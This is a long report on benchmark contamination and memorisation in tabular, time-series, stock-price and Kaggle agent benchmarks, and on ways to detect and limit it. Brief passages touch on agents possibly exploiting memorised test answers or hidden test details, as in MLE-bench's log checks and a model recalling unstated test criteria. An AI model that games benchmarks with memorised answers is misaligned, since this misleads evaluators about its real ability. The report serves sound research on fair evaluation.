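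*Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (Capano and Böhler, 2026) found signs of memorisation in related models only under specific circumstances, such as fine-tuning on a single task with many passes over the same samples. Tabula-8B trained on each distinct table at most once, so by this evidence it is less likely to have memorised individual records. However, it could still have seen some records more than once in altered copies of a table.

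Sanatizadeh, Fatemi and colleagues (2026) report results less favourable to language models in *Generalization or Memorization?*. They compared language models, including teams of several working together, with software that automatically selects and tunes conventional methods. The conventional methods generalised more consistently, and their confidence corresponded more closely to the difficulty of each case. They call for benchmarks free of contamination, but their study doesn't show how copied datasets affected Tabula-8B's scores.

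Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular training data from a finished model. Gorla and Puduppully mention it as a possible way to settle the matter, but they consider current methods too unreliable for a corpus as large as T4. Retraining the model would be more direct. The original run took about six days on eight GPUs, and Gardner and colleagues used a tenth of that computation for several of their comparisons. At that scale, someone could train two versions of Tabula-8B in little more than a day, one with copies of the benchmark tables and one without. A short run would reach fewer of the copies in T4, so the experimenters would have to check that the first version actually trained on them.

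## Are forecasting and data-science benchmarks affected in the same way?

Tabula-8B had its best results on price histories, but in those tasks it was given the day's high and low and had to predict only the range of the close. In a forecasting benchmark, by contrast, a model predicts later values from earlier ones. Researchers usually build such benchmarks from old data, so the "future" values are already online and may be in the model's training data. Data-science benchmarks, in which a model writes a program to make the predictions, often reuse old Kaggle competitions, and the winners' methods are online too.

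### Models trained on many time series

A time series is a sequence of values recorded at regular intervals, such as a city's hourly electricity use. Forecasters traditionally fit a separate model to each series, training it on the earlier part and testing it on the later part, which keeps the test values out of training. A time-series foundation model instead trains on a large collection of series from many fields and then forecasts a new one without further training. A fair test of this ability requires series the model has never seen.

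Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 time-series models published up to January 2026. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6%, or about 24, had never been part of any model's training data. Datasets used to train one model are often used to test another. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand, Chronos and TimesFM were tested on it as unseen data, and Moirai's developers split it between training and testing.

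Altered and renamed copies make the overlaps hard to find. A dataset called "Elecdemand" contains part of the Australian data with every value divided by 1,000. Another electricity dataset circulates under the names "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL". Names can also suggest a match where there is none. Two collections include ride-sharing data from 2015 and cite the same source, but one has Uber's rides and the other has Lyft's.

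Copies are also harder to find when the time interval has changed. Chronos was trained on solar power data from all US states at five-minute and hourly intervals, and one benchmark tests models on the Alabama data at intervals from ten minutes to a week. The weekly values combine many shorter readings, so a search for matching numbers would miss them. Someone reading the data is unlikely to recognise it either, because a time series has no intuitive meaning, as *It's TIME* (2026) points out.

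### Moirai with and without leaked data

GIFT-Eval, the benchmark with the Alabama data, has 23 test datasets. In *GIFT-Eval*, Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) also assembled a training collection of about 230 billion data points that excludes the test data. They retrained Moirai on it and compared the result with the original Moirai, whose training data overlapped with the benchmark. Meyer and colleagues put the overlap at only 0.1%.

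The table gives forecast errors for Seattle road traffic, measured every five minutes. The errors appear to be relative to those of a simple forecast that repeats earlier values. The medium and long forecasts extend 10 and 15 times as far ahead as the short ones.

| Moirai's size | Short: leaked | Short: clean | Medium: leaked | Medium: clean | Long: leaked | Long: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
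| Small | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Base | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Large | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

For the large model, leakage reduced the error by 20% on short forecasts and by 61% on medium ones. Models trained without leaked data barely improved with size, while those trained with it improved a great deal, which fits the finding from text benchmarks that larger models memorise more. Memorisation probably helps more with longer forecasts because recent values are less useful for predicting the distant future.

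The effect varied by dataset, and on taxi data all three leaked models made worse medium-length forecasts than the clean ones. Across four sets of results, Meyer and colleagues report that leakage lowered the error by an average of 0.08 on short forecasts, 0.15 on medium ones and 0.29 on long ones. But two of the four sets, both with hourly data, share six identical pairs of values in their table, probably because of a copying error. Without those two, the averages are about 0.09, 0.12 and 0.20, and the large model's average gain falls from 0.34 to 0.18, about the same as the base model's.

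Some of the gain may come from permitted training data rather than memorised test values. GIFT-Eval tests on the last 10% of each series, and a conventional model may train on the other 90%. If the original Moirai trained on the whole Seattle series, it could have learned the city's usual traffic patterns from the permitted part, while the clean version was not trained on any of it. Training a third version on only the first 90% would show how much the test values themselves contributed.

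Leaks also happen by accident. Meyer and colleagues describe a benchmark that included three datasets that some of the tested models had trained on. Measured by squared error, those models beat the best alternative by 47% to 184% on the three datasets, but by only 0.3% to 14% on the rest. An error can't fall by more than 100%, so the 184% is presumably the gap as a share of the smaller error.

### Leakage through shared events

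A time-series model can also benefit from training data that includes no part of the test series. Share prices fell around the world when the COVID-19 pandemic began in early 2020. A model trained on Germany's DAX index through 2020 has learned the shape of that fall and can use it to "forecast" the American S&P 500 over the same months. Meyer and colleagues call this indirect leakage.

Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) ran an experiment on public transport in Madrid. They trained a model on bus, road and train traffic and held back the metro's passenger numbers as a test. The average error was 439 when all the training data stopped before the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when the other series continued to the end of that period. The conditions were close to ideal for leakage, because almost every training series rose and fell with the metro's passenger numbers.

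Meyer and colleagues then tried a case in which most of the training data was irrelevant, training a small model on 484 series, only seven of which were share indices. In one version the indices ended in December 2019, and in the other they continued through December 2020. Both versions were tested on the S&P 500, which was in neither training set. Over ten training runs, the average error up to 1 May 2020 was 217 for the version that ended in 2019 and 190 for the other, which is 12% lower. The difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. After 1 May the two versions did equally well.

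Some of the 12% may come from legitimate learning. The index data began in 2015 or later, so the version whose data ended in 2019 had no examples of a crash on this scale. The second version could have learned how crashes usually unfold, which would also help it forecast a future one. Giving both versions data from the 2008 financial crisis would help separate this general learning from knowledge of the 2020 crash in particular. The researchers also tuned the second version's settings on index values from late 2020, which fall within the test year.

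Similar overlaps are common in existing collections. The training data of several models includes Melbourne weather data that covers the test period of a dataset on the city's pedestrians. Nobody has measured whether this helps the models, and Meyer and colleagues say the size of indirect leakage in real foundation models is largely unknown.

### Benchmarks built from new data

Several benchmarks from 2026 try to avoid both kinds of leakage by using recent or future values. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) describes one that continually collects public data and scores each model only on tasks issued after the model joined. Another, Impermanent, uses GitHub activity and requires every forecast before the outcome is known. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) contrasts this requirement with its own main test, which uses electricity data from after the models'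 release but has the models forecast once the outcomes are available. That design keeps the test values out of the models' training data, but the researchers could still see the outcomes before running the test.

The TIME benchmark, introduced in *It's TIME*, takes the simpler approach of using newly collected datasets. *TSFMAudit* (2026) presents a method for detecting whether a model has trained on a dataset and applies it to six models and 50 TIME datasets. The method flagged 8 of the 300 model-dataset pairs. The paper assumes that all eight are false alarms, because researchers assembled TIME after the models' release, and cites the low rate as support for TIME's freshness. That reasoning is partly circular, and the assumption may be wrong, because a newly assembled dataset can still contain old values or values that correlate with a series in the training data.

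Entirely new test values may still come from a source the model saw in training. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) argues that training on similar data can give a model an advantage even when the test period is absent from its training data. That advantage is useful to someone who wants to forecast next month's traffic in Seattle. It would make the score misleading only if the benchmark claimed to measure performance on unfamiliar kinds of data.

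### Language models and past prices

Economists sometimes test a language model by asking it to forecast something that has already happened. They give it only information from before the event, which prevents leakage through the inputs. But as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) explains, the outcome may already be in the model's parameters. This is a form of look-ahead bias, the use of information that was not available at the time.

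In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested what GPT-4o remembers by asking a version with an October 2023 knowledge cutoff for the closing values of three US share indices on each trading day from 1990 to February 2025. The prompt gave only the date. The table shows the average error and how often the answers implied the correct direction of change from the previous day.

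| Index | Error before cutoff | Error after cutoff | Correct direction before | Correct direction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.61% | 16.87% | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| Dow Jones | 0.53% | 13.01% | 80.7% | 49.3% |
| Nasdaq | 1.80% | 20.48% | 69.4% | 44.0% |

The direction figures are clearer evidence of memory than the level figures. Errors in the level would have grown after the cutoff in any case, because share prices rose and GPT-4o's answers stayed too low. When the prompt includes the previous two days' closing values, the S&P 500 error rises only from 0.50% before the cutoff to 0.64% after it, since an index rarely moves far in a day. But the model gets the direction right 81% of the time before the cutoff and only 54% after it. A benchmark that scored only the level would therefore miss most of the effect of memory. UniPredict's price tasks are even less sensitive to memory,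 because their four ranges are wide.

Recall is better for large companies than for small ones. For month-end share prices from 2014 to 2023, GPT-4o's average error was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest. Large companies' prices probably appear on more web pages, so this fits the idea that more copies lead to better recall.

GPT-4o's average error was 0.4% for Meta's share price but 36% for Apple's, and most of its answers for Apple were too low. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that the model recalls older prices less well. Altered copies of the data could also be responsible, because Apple split its shares several times during the period and Meta did not. If the researchers' data had the original prices and GPT-4o recalled prices adjusted for later splits, a perfectly memorised answer would count as a large underestimate.

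### Why past forecasts are hard to interpret

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that no amount of testing on past data can reveal a model's real forecasting ability. Let θ be the parameters of the actual model and θₜ the parameters it would have had if its training had stopped at date t. For a question Q about what happens after t, write δ(θ, Q) for the model's answer. Look-ahead bias exists when

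δ(θ, Q) ≠ δ(θₜ, Q).

Researchers can observe only the left side. A correct answer might come from skill or memory, and a wrong answer might be a genuine forecast or an imitation of a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome. The answers alone therefore can't establish what the right side would have been.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how large the bias is. It also relies on the assumption that researchers have only the answers as evidence. They can learn more from events after the cutoff, or from models trained only on text from before a given date.

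### Instructions and masking

A common precaution is to tell the model to ignore information from after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023 and told it to use nothing from after 2010. They put this instruction in the system message, where developers set general rules for a chat, in the user message, which contains the question, or in both. The last column below shows how often the answers for quarters after 2010 were on the correct side of 2.5%.

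| Location of the instruction | Answered | Declined | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | 50 | 1 | 98.0% |
| User message | 18 | 32 | 66.7% |
| Both | 13 | 38 | 69.2% |

The instruction had almost no effect in the system message, but in the user message it led GPT-4o to decline most questions and answer the others less accurately. The paper's summary that such instructions fail therefore oversimplifies this experiment. Still, the lower accuracy doesn't prove that GPT-4o set its knowledge aside, because it could have been imitating a less informed forecaster.

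Instructions were much less effective for share prices. When the researchers told GPT-4o, in the user message, to use no knowledge from after the previous day, it still got the direction of the S&P 500 right 70% of the time, compared with 81% without the instruction. In another test, they told it to use no knowledge from after 2015. Its average error for 2016 to September 2023 was still only 0.03%, and it got the direction right on 98% of days.

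Masking removes names, dates and other details that might lead a model to recall its training data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results with investors, and asked GPT-4o to identify them. It named the right company for every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, for 66% of calls by large companies in general, and for 31% of calls by small companies.

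Dates were harder to recover. GPT-4o gave the correct quarter and year for 93% of Apple's calls but for at most 7% of calls by each of the other six leading technology companies tested. A memorized share price is of little use without the date. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) describes a benchmark for trading agents that hides company names and dates, both separately and together, so researchers can tell which a model relies on.

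GPT-4o identified companies much less often from short texts. Given a single masked headline, it identified companies in the largest size group 7.5% of the time. The researchers note that this is five times the rate of random guessing, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%. Given a month of headlines about one company, the model identified 21% of the companies when the headlines came from before its cutoff and 29% when they came from after it. It couldn't have memorized the later headlines, so the masked text must still have contained clues.

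### Comparing results across the cutoff

If memory inflates a model's forecasting scores, the model should do worse on events after its cutoff. *MemTrial* (2026) reports this pattern for agents that divide money among types of investment. With the dates hidden, GPT-4.1 mini beat an equal split by 0.13 percentage points a month before its cutoff and trailed it by 0.10 afterwards. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work in which most published trading agents failed to beat simple baselines after their cutoff.

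*Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that changing market conditions can also cause a decline of this kind, so worse results don't by themselves prove memorisation. The samples are also often small. With 17 monthly forecasts, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 12 percentage points, so a real fall of 20 points could easily go unnoticed.

When a model forecasts worse after its training cutoff, a comparison model that has not memorised the outcomes can show whether the later period was harder to predict. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) tested two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on 120 series about web-search trends. Their errors rose by about 13% after June 2024, the cutoff for both. The errors of two time-series models whose training data excluded these series changed by less than 2%, so the later period doesn't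 seem to have been much harder.

Memorised values may not account for the whole 13%. A language model also lacks background knowledge from after its cutoff, such as knowledge of a new product that people are searching for. A forecaster at the time could legitimately have had that knowledge.

*The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) applies the same idea to forecasts of share returns from news. Llama 2, whose pretraining data ends in September 2022, lost more predictive power from 2023 onwards than an older model, RoBERTa. The extra loss was in the part of the forecast that reflects a company's average over the past year, not in departures from that average. This suggests Llama 2 had memorized which companies had done well, but a comparison using a third model, ChronoGPT, was too imprecise to confirm the pattern.

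### Agents and old Kaggle competitions

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 past Kaggle competitions to test agents, language models set up to write and run code over many steps. An agent receives the competition's description and training data and has up to 24 hours to build a predictive model and submit its predictions. The benchmark compares the agent's score with those of the original human competitors and awards medals by Kaggle's rules. The best agent in 2024, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of competitions. The same software with GPT-4o won medals in 8.7%.

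The test answers may be in the models' training data. Kaggle often keeps a competition's test set private, so Chan and colleagues made new test sets from the public training data, whose answers anyone could download. The benchmark's rules therefore forbid agents from writing predictions from memory. The researchers searched the agents' logs for violations and found none.

It is harder to rule out that an agent has memorised a winning method. Winners often explain their approach on Kaggle's forums and publish their code, and an agent can follow the same approach without breaking the rules. Chan and colleagues looked for this kind of memorisation in two experiments.

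They began by measuring how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. For a document of n tokens, they defined familiarity as the average probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it:

F = (1/n) Σ p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁).

They averaged this over the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. Familiarity did not correlate with GPT-4o's score. In the other experiment, they rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name, any mention of Kaggle and unnecessary details. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of competitions with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

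These results make a large effect unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. The two medal rates have standard errors of 0.6 and 1.0 points, so a 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −2.2 to 2.4 points. A loss of 2.4 points would be more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medal rate. The rewriting also covered only the descriptions, so an agent might still recognise a competition from its data files.

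GPT-4o may also have been too weak to benefit from what it remembered, since it submitted a valid set of predictions in only 55% of attempts. Chan and colleagues say that their findings might not hold for later models, and agents soon improved. A copy of the benchmark's leaderboard page, *mle bench*, lists an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro that won medals in 43.6% of competitions in October 2025.

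Tests on newer agents have mostly looked for copied solutions. *MLE-STAR* (2025) compared an agent's solutions with popular discussions from seven competitions. A language model judged all 75 pairs and found every solution sufficiently novel. The paper doesn't report a check of whether the judge would have recognised a solution that did follow a discussion.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes a larger check on an agent called Malena. The researchers compared its programs with 1,350 human solutions to 30 competitions, using two measures of code similarity. They flagged a pair only if it scored above the 95th percentile for pairs of unrelated human solutions on both measures. None of the 924,750 pairs was flagged.

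Zero flagged pairs is fewer than one would expect even without copying. If Malena's code resembled human solutions as much as unrelated human solutions resemble each other, and the two measures were independent, about 2,300 pairs would be flagged by chance (0.05 × 0.05 × 924,750). Malena's coding style is probably quite different from that of people on Kaggle. The check is therefore good evidence against copied code, but it could miss a remembered method that an agent wrote in its own style.

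Another argument in the same paper is that Malena scored much lower when it had to write a complete solution in one attempt than when it could run and revise its code. An agent that had memorised whole solutions should have done about equally well both ways. But an agent that remembered only the main idea would still need several attempts to make it work.

*AgentGA* (2026) says that the effect of public Kaggle solutions on its results is unmeasured. Evidence from other programming benchmarks is more worrying. In one music task in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), the hidden test checks four vocal ranges that the instructions don't mention. A recent model, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, stated all four when researchers prompted it to list its instructions. This is only one task, and not a Kaggle competition, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2024 result for GPT-4o still holds.

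### Values, events and methods

What leaks determines whether removing copies of the test data would help.

| Benchmark | What can leak | Would removing every copy of the test data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Time series | The test values | Yes, if the search also finds rescaled and combined versions |
| Time series | The effects of a shared event | No, because related series still show the event |
| Past prices | The value on a given date | Partly, because news reports also give prices |
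| Kaggle competitions | The winners' methods | No, because the methods are in discussions and code |

The same event can appear many times in a corpus with no duplicate series. For example, share indices from 2020 are different series, but they all show the same crash. To exclude the crash, a developer would have to end every affected series before 2020, which would also make the model less useful for forecasting today's markets.

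The leaks also differ in how much they help with new problems. Knowing the closing value of the S&P 500 on a day in 2019 is almost no help in predicting its value next year, though knowledge of a past crash might help a little in the next one. But a method that won a Kaggle competition may work well on many similar problems, which is why human data scientists read winning solutions. *AgentGA* therefore treats its scores as a measure of what a system can do with whatever public knowledge its model has, not of its ability to solve each task from scratch.

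However, some of what people post about a competition is useful only in that competition. For example, competitors sometimes discover that a row's ID number reveals its answer. An agent that remembered this trick would score well there, but the trick wouldn't help it in other competitions. The Kaggle studies don't separate such tricks from general skill, so a high medal rate could reflect either.

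## How can a benchmark be made credible when copies cannot all be removed?

Benchmark builders can choose which datasets to use and how to report the results, even though they can't delete the copies already online. Nearly every precaution makes the benchmark smaller or harder for others to check.

### Choosing the datasets

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmark studies and kept 51 for a public leaderboard of models that make predictions from tables. They removed duplicates in four steps:

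1. Software drops datasets whose names match once it ignores capital letters and characters such as hyphens.
2. Curators look for datasets that different studies used under different names.
3. They remove alternative versions, such as the same measurements taken at a different rate or the same table with a different target column.
4. They remove separate datasets that pose the same task and come from the same source.

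This rule would reduce UniPredict's ten Pima entries to one, but a model could still have memorised the one that remains. Erickson and colleagues wrote the rule to stop any task from counting too heavily, not to keep the benchmark out of training data. TabArena includes a table called "diabetes" with 768 rows, the size of the Pima data, and one called "houses" with 20,640 rows, the size of California Housing. *FlexTab* reports copies of 15 TabArena tables in its training data.

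Some of TabArena's other rules make copying easier. Anyone must be able to download the data without an account, which lets other researchers repeat the tests but also lets web crawlers collect the files.

*Beyond IID* (2026) describes BeyondArena, the successor to TabArena. Its curators kept 142 of 1,128 datasets, and duplicates were among the main reasons for rejection. They tried using AI agents for some of the work, with limited success, and people checked every result. The curators published the selected datasets on Hugging Face, where later web crawls can collect them.

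### New and private records

In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 datasets from academic benchmarks and found leaks in 11, caused by errors such as near-duplicate rows or unsuitable splits. They built a benchmark from eight industrial datasets, four from Kaggle competitions and four from a large technology company. Each dataset is split by time, so models train on earlier records and predict later ones.

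A time-based split doesn't guarantee that the test records are new to a language model. TabReD's Kaggle competitions date from 2014 to 2024, so a model released in 2026 could have trained on both sides of the split. The four company datasets were new, but the researchers published them on Kaggle too.

Records created after a model's training cutoff can't have been in its training data, but a lower score on them can also reflect changes in the world. Rubachev and colleagues measured how much the type of split matters using models trained from scratch on each dataset, so the models couldn't have memorised anything beforehand. XGBoost's average lead over a simple neural network was 2.02% with random splits and 0.91% with time-based splits. TabR, a model that looks up similar training rows, went from 0.6% ahead of the simple network with random splits to 2.78% behind with time-based splits.

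New records are also slow to collect for some tasks. A test of five-year cancer survival needs patients diagnosed at least five years ago. TabReD, which covers mostly commercial applications such as delivery times and loan defaults, has no datasets from medicine or science.

Keeping the data private prevents copying but makes the results hard to check. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that the company's own models came first and second out of 15 on its private benchmark. One of those models, Seldon, ranked fourth of 109 entries on TabArena, which other researchers run. The two results are compatible, but outsiders can check only the TabArena ranking. A benchmark can also stop being private the first time it is used on a closed model, because testing the model means sending the questions to its developer.

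### Checking a model without its training data

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called CoDeC for models whose developers release the parameters but not the training data. The test measures how a model's confidence on a dataset item changes when the prompt includes another item from the same dataset. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra item usually raises confidence because it shows the style and format. A model that trained on the dataset has already learned these, and the extra item can lower its confidence by disrupting what it has memorised.

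For each item x, the tester calculates the average log-probability that the model gives to its tokens, with and without a randomly chosen item in front. The difference is

Δ(x) = log p(x | another item) − log p(x).

The CoDeC score is the share of records for which Δ is negative. If the extra item lowers the model's confidence on 850 of 1,000 records, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning and scores below 60% as little or no evidence of contamination.

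On 13 models with known training data, CoDeC achieved a reported AUC of 99.9%, meaning that a randomly chosen dataset from the training data would score higher than a randomly chosen unseen one 99.9% of the time. The best of three older methods reached 89.6%. Part of the separation could come from the choice of datasets, because the training sets were mostly broad sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while many of the unseen ones were benchmarks. However, fine-tuning a model on an unseen dataset also raised the dataset's score above 90%, which is better evidence that CoDeC detects training.

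CoDeC detects familiarity with a dataset, which a model can have without memorising the test records. In OLMo 7B, the scores for training sources rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of a 477,000-step run. If the data came in random order, the model had trained on only about 2% of the records by step 10,000. Fine-tuning on part of MMLU also produced high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions left out of the fine-tuning. A model that had trained only on a benchmark's official training set could therefore look contaminated.

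Even when CoDeC correctly detects contamination, it doesn't show how much a benchmark score has risen. Two models could both have a CoDeC score of 95% even if contamination had raised one model's accuracy by 20 points and the other's not at all. Zawalski and colleagues advise testers to leave out any text that might not have been in the training data, and to use only the questions if necessary. A high CoDeC score on questions alone can't show that the model also saw the answers.

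CoDeC scores also tend to be lower for larger models, which Zawalski and colleagues interpret as a sign that these models rely less on memorisation. But in the experiments with planted questions, larger models gained more accuracy from the same number of copies. A low score for a large model is therefore weak evidence that its benchmark results are sound.

Tables pose further problems for CoDeC. Changes in formatting lower the score even for training data, so a tester would need to guess the layout of the copy in the training data. Datasets of nearly identical items also get low scores, whether or not the model trained on them. This might affect table rows written as sentences, because they share most of their words. The model GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its training for chat had made it poor at continuing ordinary text. CoDeC also needs token probabilities,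 which developers of closed models often withhold.

### The seven recommendations

Gorla and Puduppully end their study of Tabula-8B with seven recommendations. The table shows which of them an outsider could follow when testing a closed model.

| Recommendation | Possible for a closed model? |
|---|---|
| 1. Report baselines and measures that allow for unequal classes | Mostly, but the original model without the new training is often unavailable |
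| 2. Report each type of task separately | Yes |
| 3. Release evaluation code, predictions and baselines | Yes |
| 4. Search the training data for altered copies and related facts | No, only the developer can |
| 5. Check that the tasks require reasoning about tables | Partly, by looking for inputs that reveal the answer |
| 6. Compare with an instruction-tuned model that has not trained on tables | Only roughly |
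| 7. As a reviewer or user, question near-perfect scores and missing checks | Yes |

For the first recommendation, they suggest Cohen's kappa as well as lift:

κ = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the accuracy the model would have if it gave the same mix of answers at random. On a dataset of Uber trips, Tabula-8B scored 8.7 points below the majority-class baseline, which always guesses the most common answer, but its kappa of 0.17 shows that it had found some pattern in the data. On the stroke dataset, both its lift over that baseline and its kappa were zero.

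The third recommendation can cause new contamination, because a public file that lists predictions beside the correct answers is another labelled copy of the test set. Researchers could release the code and part of the data while keeping some test records private, but outsiders then couldn't reproduce the full score.

The sixth method works best when both models start from the same base model, as Alpaca and Tabula-8B did. An outsider testing a closed model would have to use an unrelated model as the control, and any gap in scores could come from differences in size or other training.

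### Should stock and Kaggle data be presumed contaminated?

Gorla and Puduppully propose treating share prices and Kaggle competition data as contaminated unless there is evidence otherwise, and generally excluding them from benchmarks.

For share prices, little is lost if the presumption is wrong, because tasks like UniPredict's usually give away the answer anyway.

Excluding Kaggle data would remove many more datasets. A rule covering only competitions would remove half of TabReD. Extending it to ordinary uploads, which are just as easy to copy, would remove all of UniPredict, including the 65 datasets on which Tabula-8B failed to beat the baseline. Halving the number of datasets in a benchmark increases the standard error of its average by about 41%, and the remaining datasets may be no cleaner. Erickson and colleagues rejected many Kaggle datasets because of their licences, yet TabArena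 still includes some of the most familiar public tables.

FlexTab can be used to test the presumption because its developer, the software company SAP, trained it on real tables from public sources. Only 25 of the evaluation tables (16%) had known copies, and for two of those, all the known copies lacked the answer column. The search could have missed some copies, but the contamination it found was far from universal.

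The developers then compared FlexTab with TabPFNv2.6, which was trained only on artificial tables. FlexTab's median score was 0.2% lower than TabPFNv2.6's on evaluation tables with no known copy and 0.3% lower on those with a copy. The most extreme differences varied between the two groups, so copies may have affected a few tables, but they did not raise the typical score.

The FlexTab paper suggests that copies had little effect because the model saw each table only a few times. But if each training step used one table, 30 million steps on 300,000 tables would be about 100 draws per table. Each draw used random rows and a random target column, which probably made memorisation harder. FlexTab is also much smaller than most language models, so its results may not apply to them.

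The presumption is also nearly impossible to rebut for a closed model, because outsiders can't search its training data. The clearest exception is a dataset whose records are newer than the model's cutoff. It would be better to use the presumption to flag suspect datasets and report averages with and without them. The flag should depend on the model as well as the dataset, since a Kaggle table can be a fair test for XGBoost, which isn't pretrained.

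### Training on artificial tables

Developers can avoid most of the problem by training a model without real data. The first TabPFN, published in 2023, learned from tables that software had generated. The software draws a random network of causes and effects, assigns a random function to each link and reads the table's columns from the results. Training then minimises the average of

−log q(y* | x*, D),

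where D is a set of labelled rows, x* is a new row and q is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y*. When given a real table, the model reads some labelled rows and predicts the rest without further training. It can't recall what happened to a Titanic passenger, because it has never trained on a record of one.

Several of its successors follow the same approach. The base version of *TabPFN-2.5* and the model in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) were trained only on artificial tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a newer generator of such tables. Neuralk-AI also used only artificial tables to train Seldon, whose fourth place on TabArena shows that a model can do very well without real training data.

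Real data can still improve results, so developers have a reason to add it. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) reports that further training on real tables made TabPFNv2 more accurate on most of the datasets tested. Prior Labs made a similar version of TabPFN-2.5 using 43 tables from OpenML and Kaggle, which it first screened against TabArena and its own internal benchmarks. FlexTab's developers measured how much their training data overlapped with their evaluation tables but still reported scores on those tables.

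Real tables can influence even a model trained on artificial ones, because its developers may use them to choose its settings. For TabPFN-2.5, Prior Labs trained about 100 models with different settings, tested them on an in-house collection of datasets, and used the results to predict which of 10,000 other settings would work best. Choosing one of 10,000 options conveys at most log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits, which is too little to store one ordinary row.

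The more realistic risk is that developers adjust the artificial tables to suit a benchmark. Prior Labs tuned TabPFN-3.5's generator towards wide tables, grouped records and columns with many categories. *Beyond IID* had found earlier models weak in these areas, among others. Researchers affiliated with the company also helped build TabArena and BeyondArena. The tuning is useful if customers have such tables, but it makes the benchmark less independent of the model.

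Artificial tables may also differ from real ones, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that this mismatch can reduce a model's accuracy and make its predicted probabilities less reliable. Artificial tables do not teach a model what words mean, either. On CARTE, a benchmark with many text columns, FlexTab's accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 70.7% for TabPFNv2.6. On TabArena, which is mostly numerical, TabPFNv2.6 scored 88.7% and FlexTab 87.1%.

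A model trained only on artificial data is a good control, because copies on the web can't have raised its score. But its score doesn't show whether a language model such as Tabula-8B has learned to reason about tables, since much of a language model's advantage comes from knowing what the names in a table mean.

### A worked report

Suppose a Kaggle user uploaded a table of ferry crossings from 2018 to 2021, and the task is to predict whether each ferry left late. Researchers test a closed language model with a training cutoff of January 2026 and turn off its web search. They use XGBoost as the control. Both models get the same number of labeled examples, all from the uploaded table, and each test has 1,000 crossings.

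For the perturbed version, the researchers replace the ships' names and change wind speeds and passenger numbers by about 1%. They also move every date by exactly 52 weeks, which keeps the day of the week the same. For the post-cutoff test, they get unpublished records for March to August 2026 directly from the ferry company. The invented results are:

| Test | Majority-class baseline | Language model | XGBoost |
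|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 62% | 84% | 76% |
| Perturbed records | 62% | 77% | 75% |
| Post-cutoff records | 60% | 73% | 71% |

The language model's 22-point lift on the original records means that it does much better than always guessing the most common answer, but the improvement could come from skill, memory or a column that reveals the answer.

Its accuracy drops by 7 points on the perturbed records. Suppose it got 110 crossings right only in the original version and 40 right only in the perturbed one. The standard error of the drop is then

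√(110 + 40 − 70²/1000) / 1000 ≈ 1.2 percentage points,

so chance is an unlikely explanation. XGBoost lost only 1 point, which suggests that the changes made the task little harder. The researchers can conclude that the language model relies on exact details of the file, probably in part because it has memorised some rows. They can't conclude that memorisation added exactly 6 points. The model may still recognise some altered rows, or it may have used legitimate knowledge about the ships that the new names removed.

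The language model scores 11 points lower on the post-cutoff records than on the originals, and XGBoost scores 5 points lower. The language model's drop is 6 points larger. If the four scores are independent, this difference has a standard error of about 2.7 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 11 points. This fits the memorisation explanation but doesn't prove it, because TabReD's results show that changes over time can affect some methods more than others.

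The post-cutoff score is the best estimate of how well the model would predict new crossings. That score is 73%, 13 points above the 60% baseline. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, so the model has some real predictive ability, and the researchers should lead their report with these two figures. They should not claim that the language model predicts late ferries better than XGBoost, because its lead has shrunk from 8 points to 2, with a standard error of about 2.
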